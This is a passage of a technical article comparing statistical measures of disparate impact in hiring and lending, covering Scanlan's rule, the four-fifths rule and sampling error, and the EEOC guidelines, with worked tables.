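Swapping the groups only inverts the odds ratio, so at a positive rate of 10% in the striking plot it is either 0.42 or 2.37. The survey's criticism of its sensitivity holds up either way. With equal groups and the protected group in the numerator, the odds ratio is 0.80 at a positive rate of 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.80 again at 90%. Unlike the impact ratio, it depends on the positive rate even when positive decisions are rare. It also falls to 0.42 in the opposite corner of the experiment, where the protected group makes up 10%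 of people and 90% of decisions are positive.

The inverted formulas have since spread. Scarone and colleagues list both elift and the odds ratio with the regular group in the numerator. Their table gives results for women in Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, where the positive outcome is an income above $50,000. The impact ratio is 0.36 and the odds ratio is 3.58. Both mean that women are worse off, but a reader who assumes the whole table uses one convention would think the figures disagree.

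### Why the normalized difference was bound to win

Subtracting the two selection rates derived above gives the rate difference in the experiment:

*r* − *p* = *km* / (1 − *q*) when *m* is at most 1 − *q*

*r* − *p* = *k*(1 − *m*) / *q* when *m* is more than 1 − *q*

The fractions that multiply *k* are the two parts of *d*max, the largest possible rate difference, so the gap is always *k* × *d*max. The normalized difference divides the gap by *d*max, which leaves *k*.

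Žliobaitė derived *d*max from the same queue that defines total discrimination in the simulation. The simulation produces lower levels by mixing that queue with a random order, which is why the normalized difference recovers the proportions of the mixture. This result confirms that the formula is correct for this kind of data, but it is not evidence that the formula measures discrimination better than the other measures do.

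The survey acknowledges part of this. It describes the normalized difference as designed to be robust to imbalance and the 50% level as a definition adopted for the experiment. But it then treats the diagonal as the truth and judges every measure against it. The journal version has the same foundations, which *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues) describes as a precise condition for unbiased data and a randomized procedure for adding bias.

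The recommended measure is also closer to the rejected ones than the advice implies. When *m* is at most 1 − *q*,

normalized difference = (*r* − *p*)(1 − *q*) / *m* = 1 − *p* / *m* = 1 − elift

This holds for any data, simulated or real. The imaginary employer with 1,000 applicants had an elift of 0.77 and a normalized difference of 0.23. When *m* is more than 1 − *q*, the normalized difference is instead 1 minus the ratio of the regular group's rejection rate to the overall rejection rate.

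For a given mix of groups, the impact ratio rises and falls with elift. If two employers have the same mix of applicants, and neither has more places than it has regular applicants, the impact ratio and the normalized difference must agree on which employer treats the protected group worse. So when positive decisions are rare, where the survey's warning is strongest, replacing one measure with the other changes the scale but not the ranking of such employers.

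For example, Žliobaitė trained a standard statistical model on the Adult data to predict high incomes without using sex as an input. The rate difference between men and women was 19.9 points in the data and 17.6 points in the model's predictions, which looks like an improvement. But the model also predicted fewer high incomes overall, and the normalized difference rose from 0.54 to 0.60. The impact ratio, calculated from the same figures, also got worse, falling from about 0.36 to just over 0.3. The ratio and the normalized difference therefore both show a larger disparity in the predictions, and only the rate difference shows a smaller one.

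The printed formula for the normalized difference is flawed when the protected group does better, because it always divides by the largest gap possible in the regular group's favour. Suppose 90% of people are in the protected group, and they receive all the positive decisions while the regular group receives none. The rate difference is −1, but *d*max is only 0.11, so the formula gives −9. The survey's table of limits lists −1 for this case. The calculation needs a second maximum, min(*m* / *q*, (1 − *m*) / (1 − *q*)), to follow the diagonal at negative levels when the groups differ in size.

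### Other definitions favour other measures

Scarone and colleagues define bias as the share of the protected group's expected positive decisions that are missing. Their measure, Uniform Bias, is 1 minus elift with the protected group in the numerator. It matches the normalized difference when *m* is at most 1 − *q*. They report 0.545 for the Adult data, and Žliobaitė's normalized difference for the half of the file used for testing is 0.544.

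When positive decisions are common, the two definitions give very different results. Suppose 9,000 people in the protected group and 1,000 in the regular group compete for 9,000 places, and the regular group goes first. All 1,000 of its members are selected, along with 8,000 of the protected group. Under Žliobaitė's definition, this is 100% discrimination, because no other outcome could have been worse for the protected group. Under the definition of Scarone and colleagues, the bias is 1.2%, because the protected group got 100 fewer places than the 8,100 it should have had. The rate difference is 11 points and the impact ratio is 0.89.

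It is just as easy to design a benchmark that favors the impact ratio. If a recruiter throws away a tenth of the protected group's applications unread and treats all the others alike, the protected group's selection rate is 90% of the regular group's. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90 whatever share of the remaining applicants the recruiter hires. If the groups are the same size, the normalized difference is 0.05 when the recruiter hires half of the remaining applicants and 1 when the recruiter hires all of them. By this benchmark, the impact ratio measures the recruiter's conduct perfectly, and the normalized difference exaggerates it when positive decisions are common.

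## Can a ratio change when the groups and the rule stay the same and only the cut-off moves?

Many employers and lenders give each person a score, such as a test result or a credit score, and select everyone above a cut-off. When the cut-off moves, the ratios usually change too, even though everyone's score stays the same.

### A cut-off on two bell curves

The usual model assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, and that the two curves have the same spread but different averages. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of a group score within one standard deviation of the group's average. The underlying gap, *g*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

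A gap of 0.1 is small, since 46% of the protected group still score above the regular group's average. Suppose an employer sets the cut-off so that 1% of the regular group passes. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.326 standard deviations above the average. The protected group's average is 0.1 lower, so its members have to score 2.426 standard deviations above their own average, and only 0.76% of them do. In symbols,

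*p* = Φ(*z* − *g*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations from its average, and *z* is the number for which Φ(*z*) equals the regular group's selection rate, *r*. The table applies this formula to three cut-offs, with *g* fixed at 0.1.

| Regular group's selection rate | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group's selection rate | 0.76% | 46.0% | 98.7% |
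| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.002 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| Odds ratio | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rate difference | 0.24 points | 4.0 points | 0.30 points |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every column, but only the strictest cut-off fails the four-fifths rule. With this gap, an employer fails the rule whenever it selects fewer than about 3.7% of the regular group.

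The same formula shows how wide the underlying gap must be before the impact ratio drops to 0.8.

| Regular group's selection rate | 1% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying gap at which the impact ratio is 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.51 |

An employer that selects 99% of the regular group can pass the four-fifths rule with a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. With a gap that large, fewer than 7% of the protected group score above the regular group's average. In this model, the least selective employer in the table can pass with a gap about 18 times as large as the most selective employer can.

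### Scanlan's pattern

James Scanlan, a lawyer, has been writing about this effect since 1987. In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) writes that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between two groups' rates of having it tends to grow, while the relative difference between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. A relative difference is how far the ratio of the two rates is from 1.

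His standard example is a test on which the two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation. At a high pass mark, 20% of the regular group and 37% of the protected group fail. At a lower pass mark, 5% and about 13% fail. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.6, while the ratio of pass rates rises from 0.79 to 0.92. Lowering the pass mark therefore brings the test within the four-fifths rule but makes the disparity in failures look worse.

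The pattern also appears in real data. Scanlan holds US incomes for 2004 fixed and moves only the poverty line. With the line at 125% of its official level, 31.0% of black people and 14.9% of white people fall below it, a ratio of 2.1. At 75% of the official level, the shares are 17.8% and 7.2%, a ratio of 2.5. Lowering the line also raises the share of black people above it from 81% to 89% of the white share.

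Raising the cut-off lowers both ratios because the number of protected people relative to regular people falls as scores rise. If the two groups are equal in size and the underlying gap is half a standard deviation, there are about 240 protected people for every 100 regular people at a score two standard deviations below the regular group's average, 88 at the average and 32 at two standard deviations above it. The impact ratio is the average of these counts over all the regular people above the cut-off, divided by 100. Raising the cut-off removes the highest counts from that average, so the impact ratio falls. The rejection ratio is the same average for the regular people below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off adds lower counts to it, so the rejection ratio also falls, closer to 1.

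### Where the pattern breaks down

This explanation works only if the counts never rise as scores go up. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) prove in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* that this condition is enough to produce both halves of the pattern. Two bell curves with equal spread satisfy it, as do two flat distributions of equal width and two logistic curves, which look like bell curves with slightly thicker tails. Bell curves with unequal spread do not, and neither do some other shapes with thick tails.

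Unequal spread can change the impact ratio a great deal. In one of Thomas and Hettmansperger's examples, the protected group's average is 0.1 standard deviations below the regular group's, but its scores spread 10% more widely. The impact ratio is 0.93 when half of the regular group passes. It rises to 1.37 when only 1% passes, because the wider spread puts more of the protected group at both extremes. If the protected group's spread were 10% narrower than the regular group's, the ratio at the 1% cut-off would be 0.35. With the same averages and equal spreads, as in the first table, it is 0.76.

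Scanlan (2013), in *Measuring Health and Healthcare Disparities*, says the pattern for the two relative differences holds as long as the distributions are not highly irregular. That qualification is too weak, because a bell curve with a 10% wider spread can break the pattern without being highly irregular. Elsewhere Scanlan has called the pattern "essentially universal", a claim Thomas and Hettmansperger say is certainly false.

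They do find that the pattern can survive some difference in spread if the averages are far enough apart and the cut-off stays within a realistic range. Their best example is the reading section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They put the averages at 429 for African Americans and 531 for whites, with standard deviations of 103 and 100. If a college raised its cut-off from 400 to 600, the impact ratio would fall from 0.68 to 0.20, and on the same curves the rejection ratio would fall from 4.1 to 1.3. (This assumes that everyone who took the test applies, whereas real applicants tend to choose colleges that might accept them.)

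More broadly, they object that Scanlan applies the model to decisions that involve no score or cut-off. For example, police officers making arrests in many different situations do not behave like an admissions office with a minimum test score.

Schield avoids assumptions about shape by looking only at how much each group's rate changes. If rejections become rarer in both groups, the rejection ratio rises whenever the regular group's rejection rate falls by a larger percentage than the protected group's. But this doesn't guarantee that the impact ratio moves closer to 1. In Schield's example, the protected group's rejection rate falls by 25%, and the regular group's falls by 25%, 35%, 56% or 75%. The table applies these reductions to starting rejection rates of 60% for the protected group and 40% for the regular group.

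| | Protected group rejected | Regular group rejected | Rejection ratio | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Regular group's rate cut by 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| Cut by 35% | 45% | 26% | 1.73 | 0.74 |
| Cut by 56% | 45% | 17.5% | 2.57 | 0.67 |
| Cut by 75% | 45% | 10% | 4.50 | 0.61 |

Rejections become rarer in every case, but Scanlan's full pattern appears only with the 35% cut. With the 75% cut, both ratios move further from 1.

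A change of rule can also reduce the rejection ratio. Schield imagines a school that suspends 20% of disadvantaged pupils and 10% of other pupils, then stops suspending anyone for minor offences. If those offences accounted for three quarters of the disadvantaged pupils' suspensions and half of the other pupils', both rates fall to 5% and the disparity disappears. The school has dropped one of several grounds for suspension rather than moved a cut-off along a single scale.

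Schield also misstates the condition that Thomas and Hettmansperger proved, describing it as a requirement that the protected group do no better than the regular group at any cut-off. Even when that requirement is met, the relative difference in selection can still grow as selection becomes more common. Suppose 40% of each group have high scores, while 20% of the protected group and 40% of the regular group have middling ones. Selecting only the high scorers gives an impact ratio of 1. Adding the middling scorers makes the selection rates 60% and 80%, so the impact ratio falls to 0.75, although the protected group is never ahead.

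### Four employers, four rankings

Scanlan's main argument concerns four imaginary employers. The applicants from the two groups are equally qualified, so any difference in hiring rates comes from bias. The task is to rank the employers from most to least biased. The impact ratios and odds ratios given here are the inverse of Scanlan's.

| Employer | Regular group hired | Protected group hired | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
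|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9.0% | 0.45 | 1.14 | 11.0 points | 0.40 |
| B | 40% | 22.6% | 0.56 | 1.29 | 17.4 points | 0.44 |
| C | 70% | 51.0% | 0.73 | 1.63 | 19.0 points | 0.45 |
| D | 80% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 1.83 | 16.6 points | 0.43 |

The impact ratio gives the order A, B, C, D from worst to best, and the rejection ratio gives the reverse. The rate difference gives C, B, D, A, and the odds ratio gives the reverse of that, A, D, B, C.

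Scanlan calculated all four pairs of rates from the same underlying gap, half a standard deviation. He concludes that the four employers are equally biased, as far as anyone can measure bias from these rates, and that any measure that gives them different values is unsound. The normalized difference also gives them different values. If the groups are the same size, it is 0.38 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.29 for D. It ranks the employers in the same order as the odds ratio does.

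His alternative is to work backwards from the two selection rates to the underlying gap. This figure is the probit difference, after a statistical model based on the bell curve:

probit difference = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*p*)

Here *z*(*r*) is the number for which Φ(*z*) equals *r*, and *z*(*p*) is the same for *p*. For employer A, *z*(0.20) is −0.84 and *z*(0.09) is −1.34, so the difference is 0.5. The difference is also 0.5 for the other three employers, but only because Scanlan used bell curves to create their rates.

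### Every measure is constant for some shape of scores

The odds ratio stays the same at every cut-off if scores follow logistic curves. For a group with average *a*, the share scoring above a cut-off *c* is then

1 / (1 + e^((*c* − *a*)/*s*))

where *s* sets the spread, which is the same for both groups. Dividing this share by the share below the cut-off gives the group's odds of selection, which simplify to e^((*a* − *c*)/*s*). Now divide the protected group's odds by the regular group's. Writing *a*P and *a*R for the two averages,

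odds ratio = e^((*a*P − *c*)/*s*) / e^((*a*R − *c*)/*s*) = e^((*a*P − *a*R)/*s*)

The cut-off has cancelled out. Other shapes keep other measures constant in the same way:

| Measure that stays constant | Shape of both groups' scores |
|---|---|
| Probit difference | Bell curves with equal spread |
| Odds ratio | Logistic curves with equal spread |
| Rate difference | Flat distributions of equal width |
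| Impact ratio | Exponential curves with a long tail of high scores |
| Rejection ratio | Exponential curves with a long tail of low scores |

On an exponential curve with a tail of high scores, each extra point on the cut-off removes the same percentage of the people still above it. Both groups therefore shrink by the same percentage, and the ratio between them stays the same. The results for the flat and exponential shapes hold only while the cut-off is within the range of both groups' scores. Scanlan mentions the flat case as an exception to his patterns for the rate difference and the odds ratio.

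Logistic and normal curves look much alike, but they can give different audit results. With an underlying gap of 0.1 standard deviations and a cut-off that 1% of the regular group passes, normal curves give an impact ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, while logistic curves give 0.84, which passes. The results differ because a very selective employer hires only from the upper tail, and the two shapes differ most in the tails, in relative terms.

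This makes it hard to claim that discrimination is "the same" at two different overall positive rates. Suppose an employer hires 50% of the regular group and 46% of the protected group. The next year it has fewer jobs and hires only 10% of the regular group. What percentage of the protected group would it hire if it treated them as before?

| Measure assumed to stay constant | Protected group hired in the second year | Impact ratio in the second year |
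|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 9.2% | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio | 8.6% | 0.86 |
| Probit difference | 8.3% | 0.83 |
| Rate difference | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| Rejection ratio | 2.8% | 0.28 |

In each row, the employer's treatment of the protected group is unchanged according to one of the measures, but the last two rows fail the four-fifths rule. The question can't be answered without choosing a model of how scores turn into decisions. The first year's figures can't show which model is right, because each of the five models can reproduce any single pair of selection rates exactly.

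Data from several cut-offs can help show whether bell curves describe the groups well. In the poverty example, Scanlan reports probit differences of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 as the line moves from 125% to 100% to 75% of its official level. The odds ratio for being above the line changes more, from 0.39 to 0.36. Bell curves therefore describe this part of the data fairly well. Thomas and Hettmansperger find that bell curves fit the same incomes poorly over a wider range, but they measure income in its original units. The probit difference requires only that some stretching or squeezing of the income scale turns both groups' incomes into bell curves with equal spread, because such rescaling doesn't change who falls below a line.

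### Can only one ranking be right?

Health researchers also have to choose between a ratio and a difference when they compare rates of illness or treatment. According to Scanlan, some of them, including Harper and Lynch, treat this choice as a value judgment, holding that the difference best reflects the extra burden on the disadvantaged group and the ratio best reflects the degree of inequity. Scanlan replies that it would be absurd to call one employer more biased in hiring and another more biased in rejecting, since the same decisions produce both the hiring and rejection rates. In Scanlan's view, each employer is biased to some particular degree, so only one ranking of the two employers can be correct.

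People who discuss "the" relative difference often forget that there are two, one for selection rates and one for rejection rates. Employer A looks worse than C by impact ratio, but C looks worse than A by rate difference. Since A's gap is smaller than C's, A's impact ratio can only be lower because its regular group has a lower selection rate, and therefore a higher rejection rate, than C's. Dividing A's smaller gap by that higher rejection rate must make A look better than C. So whenever the impact ratio and the rate difference disagree about which of two cases is worse, the rejection ratio agrees with the rate difference. Anyone who prefers a ratio on moral grounds still has to explain why it should be the ratio of selection rates rather than rejection rates.

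Scanlan's conclusion that the four employers are equally biased depends on how the bias works. If each employer subtracts half a standard deviation from every protected applicant's score, their conduct is identical and he is right. But if they instead discard some of the protected group's applications and score the rest fairly, A must discard 55% of them, B 44%, C 27% and D 21% to produce the same hiring rates. A is then the most biased, and the impact ratio ranks the employers correctly. Both explanations fit the same hiring rates, so the rates cannot show which is true. Scanlan acknowledges that we can rarely be sure the underlying distributions are normal, but he still considers the probit difference better than the standard measures when people use those without allowing for how common the outcome is.

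People have reasons to compare hiring outcomes besides judging how biased each employer is, even if that question has only one right answer. For every 100 protected applicants, C hires 19 fewer than it would at the regular group's rate, and A hires 11 fewer. If the two employers have equally many protected applicants, someone counting lost jobs should therefore be more concerned about C. Someone comparing individual chances should be more concerned about A, where a protected applicant has less than half a regular applicant's chance of being hired, compared with almost three quarters at C. Both comparisons hold however the scores are distributed, and neither requires knowing what caused the gap.

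Under Scanlan's pattern, a bad outcome often declines by a smaller percentage in the disadvantaged group, which can also seem to imply that social progress makes inequality worse. Lambert and Subramanian (2014), in *Group Inequalities and ‘Scanlan’s Rule’*, accept that the pattern is widespread but consider such implications "probably unfounded". They think the pattern strengthens the case for affirmative action in a range of situations.

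## How often does chance alone produce a failing ratio?

In a real audit, each group's selection rate depends partly on chance. An employer that treats two groups identically will rarely hire exactly the same share of each, because the applicants differ from one round to the next.

Chance is a separate problem from the arithmetic of ratios, and it has less effect when more people apply. Selection rates of 1% and 3% give an impact ratio of 0.33 regardless of the number of applicants. But if an employer hires 1 of 100 protected applicants and 3 of 100 others, one more protected hire would double the ratio to 0.67. If it hires 10 of 1,000 and 30 of 1,000, one more protected hire would raise the ratio only to 0.37.

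### The standard error of the impact ratio

A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. For a ratio, statisticians usually calculate the standard error of its logarithm, because the log of *p* / *r* is ln *p* − ln *r*, and the variance of the difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

With *n*P people in the protected group, the observed selection rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*P. A small change in *p* changes ln *p* by 1 / *p* times as much, so the variance of ln *p* is roughly that figure divided by *p*², or (1 − *p*) / (*n*P*p*). Adding the same term for the regular group gives

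standard error of ln(impact ratio) ≈ √[ (1 − *p*) / (*n*P*p*) + (1 − *r*) / (*n*R*r*) ]

Each term equals 1 divided by the number selected, minus 1 divided by the number of applicants. When positive decisions are rare, the second part hardly matters, so the uncertainty depends almost entirely on how many people the employer selects. The standard error is 0.44 when an employer hires 10 out of 200 applicants from each group, and 0.45 when it hires 10 out of 10,000.

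The table shows what chance does to two groups of 200 with identical true selection rates.

| True selection rate in both groups | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number selected per group | 10 | 100 | 190 |
| Standard error of the log impact ratio | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Range of the impact ratio in about 95% of cases | 0.43 to 2.35 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.96 to 1.05 |
| Standard error of the rate difference | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |

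Chance produces smaller percentage-point gaps at a 5% selection rate than at 50%. But the impact ratio is far less stable at 5%, because its divisor is much smaller. For the same reason, the rejection ratio is far less stable at a 95% selection rate, where its standard error is 0.44. The odds ratio is unstable at both very low and very high selection rates.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of standard error to medical AI. In one example, a model detects 75% of cases in both groups and misses 25%. To have a good chance of showing that the two groups' detection rates are within a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25, an auditor needs about 1,230 patients. Showing the same for the rates of missed cases takes about 11,070 patients. That is nine times as many because (1 − *p*) / *p* in the formula is 1/3 for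 a rate of 75% and 3 for a rate of 25%.

### Two groups of 200 with equal chances

The standard error is an approximation, but binomial probabilities give the false-alarm rate of the four-fifths rule directly. If every person in both groups has the same chance of selection, independently of everyone else, the false-alarm rate is the combined probability of all pairs of totals in which the lower is less than 80% of the higher, such as 10 and 7 but not 10 and 8.

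| True selection rate in both groups | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing the four-fifths rule | 78% | 60% | 45% | 26% | 3% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

An employer that selects 5% of applicants and treats everyone alike therefore fails more often than it passes. The protected group has the lower selection rate in half of these failures, because the rule compares the lower rate with the higher one regardless of which group is which. An auditor who checks only the protected group would get a false alarm 30% of the time.

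At a selection rate of 95%, chance almost never produces a failing impact ratio. But rejections are then as rare as selections are at a 5% selection rate, so in 60% of cases chance makes one group's rejection rate more than 1.25 times the other's.

To keep false alarms to about 5%, each group needs around 150 people if the true selection rate is 50%, and around 2,900 if it is 5%. In the second case, the employer would select nearly 150 people from each group.

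### Early warnings and simulated hiring

*Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that an advisory committee first suggested the four-fifths rule because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people enforcing employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then adopted it without any simulations of how it would behave.

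Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) calculated error rates for two and three groups. It found that the rule could often flag employers whose groups all had the same chance of passing, and could often miss real differences. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, from the same year, gave exact error probabilities for an employer that decides in advance how many people to select.

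In Boardman's setting, a difference of one job can decide whether the results meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose 200 people apply, 24 of them from the protected group, and the employer fills 20 jobs by lottery. The protected group would get 2.4 jobs on average. If it gets one or none, which happens 27% of the time, its impact ratio is below 0.8. If it gets three, its selection rate is 12.5% against 9.7% for the regular group, so the regular group's ratio is below 0.8. Both groups meet the rule only if the protected group gets exactly two jobs, which happens 29% of the time.

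Roth and colleagues simulated a more realistic two-stage procedure, in which applicants had to pass one selection step to reach the next. In their first study, the two groups had identical score distributions. They varied the minority group's share of the applicants and used pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 people. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and a selection rate of 10% or 30% on the test, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time. False alarms were most common in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires.

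The second study used score differences typical of real selection tests. A cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the rule in about 75% of simulations. These violations reflected both real differences in average scores and chance, but an auditor cannot tell from the rule alone how much each contributed.

### What a significance test adds, and what it misses

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, the gap is significant if that probability is below 5%. When a simulated employer failed the four-fifths rule, Roth and colleagues also ran Fisher's exact test for the two smaller pools or a chi-square test for the largest. This removed many of the false alarms, but it also reduced the number of signals in the second study, where the groups' scores really differed.

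That second effect is a drawback. In the lottery example, the chance that none of the 24 protected applicants gets a job is 6.7%. An employer could therefore reject all of them on purpose, and the gap would still not be significant at the 5% level. The test avoids false alarms about the protected group here only because it can't flag any shortfall in that group's hiring.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose each group has 200 people and the protected group's true selection rate is 70% of the regular group's.

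| | Regular group's true rate 5% | Regular group's true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group's true rate | 3.5% | 35% |
| Chance that a significance test detects the difference | About 11% | About 86% |
| People needed per group for 80% power | About 2,800 | About 170 |

In the left-hand column, where the true impact ratio is 0.7, the protected group fails the four-fifths rule 60% of the time. The rule detects the disparity more often than the test, which does so 11% of the time, but the group would also fail the rule 30% of the time under equal treatment. A failing ratio is only twice as likely when the true ratio is 0.7 as when it is 1, so it is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

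Very large samples create the opposite problem. A statistically significant difference is probably real, but it may be too small to matter. If a lender approves 95.0% of one group and 95.5% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, yet the impact ratio is 0.995.

A gap that isn't significant also doesn't show that a system is fair. Watson and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first sets limits for the ratio, such as 0.80 to 1.25, and concludes that the groups fare similarly only if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside them. By this method, an employer whose true selection rates are equal would need about 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the test if both rates are 50%, and about 6,500 if both are 5%. With 200 people per group and rates of 5%, the interval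 would nearly always be too wide to show equivalence.

When sampling error leaves a pass-fail verdict uncertain, small technical choices can also change it. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models run with different numerical settings, such as reduced arithmetic precision. In one after-the-fact comparison, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval included the 0.05 cut-off changed with the settings. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the cut-off changed.

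### Comparing every group with the luckiest one

Many audits cover more than two groups. If the true selection rates are equal, the group with the highest observed rate ranks first only by chance, and the four-fifths rule compares every other group with that inflated rate. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different numbers of groups, each with 200 people and the same true selection rate.

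| Number of groups | Chance that at least one fails, at a 5% rate | Chance that at least one fails, at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 3% |
| 3 | 85% | 7% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 22% |

Very small groups make this worse. Suppose an employer selects about 5% of several large groups, and another group has only ten members, each with the same 5% chance. The audit will report a failure whether or not the employer selects anyone from the small group. The employer selects none of the ten 60% of the time, which gives that group an impact ratio of 0. Otherwise, the small group's selection rate is at least 10%, and all the large groups have impact ratios of about 0.5 or lower.

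Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarizing differences among many groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. They divided 5,000 simulated people equally among 5 to 150 groups with known true rates. On average, all six measures overstated the true disparity, and they overstated it more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor may therefore find more disparity by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands.

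A confidence interval around such a measure doesn't remove the bias. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the measure for each. The observed rates already contain random error, and resampling adds more. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true rates, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 runs. After a correction for both sources of error, about 99% did. On the Adult census data, uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in how often a model recognized high earners, while the corrected intervals included zero. Their correction is for the variance between groups, so it does not produce a corrected impact ratio.

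*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake in an early draft of the paper. The benchmark gives AI models identical job, loan and patient profiles under six kinds of names, which signal three racial groups and two genders. The draft compared the spread of scores across the six kinds of names with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft treated as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers, so normally distributed noise alone would make the spread 2.25 times as large on average.

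Their remedy is to shuffle the name labels within each set of matched profiles thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data give a spread among the six group averages at least as wide as the real one. An auditor of hiring decisions could do the same by shuffling group labels among applicants and recalculating the lowest impact ratio each time. Each shuffled ratio, like the real one, would use the group with the highest selection rate as its baseline, and that group's rate may be highest partly by chance.

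### A ratio based on 69 documents

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, declined to draw conclusions from an unstable ratio. They trained models to predict which human-rights articles applicants to the European Court of Human Rights had invoked, and tested whether a method for reducing stereotypes made the predictions fairer. For the gender comparison, a keyword search divided 1,000 test documents into 931 "protected" and 69 "unprotected" ones. (The keywords include "he" and "man" as well as "she" and "woman", so this compares documents that use gendered words with documents that don't, not women with men.)

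The average ratio of positive predictions rose from 2.44 for the original model to 3.56 for the modified one, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.73 across five training runs. El Kacemi and colleagues attributed the instability to the group's small size and based their conclusions on other measures. One of these was the rate difference, whose average size rose only from 14.9 to 15.6 points.

Those standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of documents. They measure only how much the results vary when the model is retrained, because all five runs used the same 69 documents. Article 2, on the right to life, applies to 56 of the 1,000 test documents. A model that predicted it at that rate in both groups would do so for about four of the 69. With so few positive predictions, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.5, so chance could plausibly multiply or divide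 the ratio by 2.7.

The rate difference is also imprecise here. For Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, it was 31.8 points in one run of the original model, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 43.0.

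## How does this affect audits of hiring tools, where few people are selected?

Most employers reject most applicants, so a gap of one or two percentage points between groups' selection rates can produce a very low impact ratio. The 0.8 threshold also comes from hiring, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted together in 1978.

### The threshold and its exceptions

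Under the text that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publishes, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, but it does not by itself put an employer in breach. The agencies then treat the hiring procedure as discriminatory unless the employer validates it by showing, usually with a technical study, that the procedure predicts or represents job performance. In practice, the ratio helps determine which employers have to produce such a study.

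Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference in selection rates is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In that case the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

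Another exception covers special recruiting. Suppose an employer hires 100 of 1,000 men and 10 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 1. It then runs a campaign that attracts 100 more women, most of them with less experience, and hires four of them. The employer has hired more women, but their selection rate has dropped to 7% and the ratio to 0.70.

In 1979 the agencies published questions and answers on the guidelines, with two examples of why the threshold is only a rule of thumb. In the first, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. In the second, nationwide statistics show that rejecting people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people.

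| | Hiring example | Arrest-record example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group's selection rate | 15% | 90% |
| Regular group's selection rate | 20% | 96% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.06 | 2.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Rate difference | 5 points | 6 points |

The agencies would not assume adverse impact in the first case, although it fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer had hired one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the black selection rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. (Elift is 0.79 here and the normalized difference is 0.21, but neither reflects how small the numbers are.) The agencies would find adverse impact in the second case, although it passes the rule easily, because the sample was large and Hispanic people were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. That comparison is the rejection ratio, so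 the agencies switched measures when nearly everyone passed.

The guidelines also tell auditors where to start. If the whole hiring process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its separate steps. This matters because impact ratios multiply from one step to the next. Take 1,000 applicants from each group and three steps:

| People remaining | Regular group | Protected group | Impact ratio of the step | Impact ratio so far |
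|---|---|---|---|---|
| After résumé screening | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After a test | 200 | 162 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
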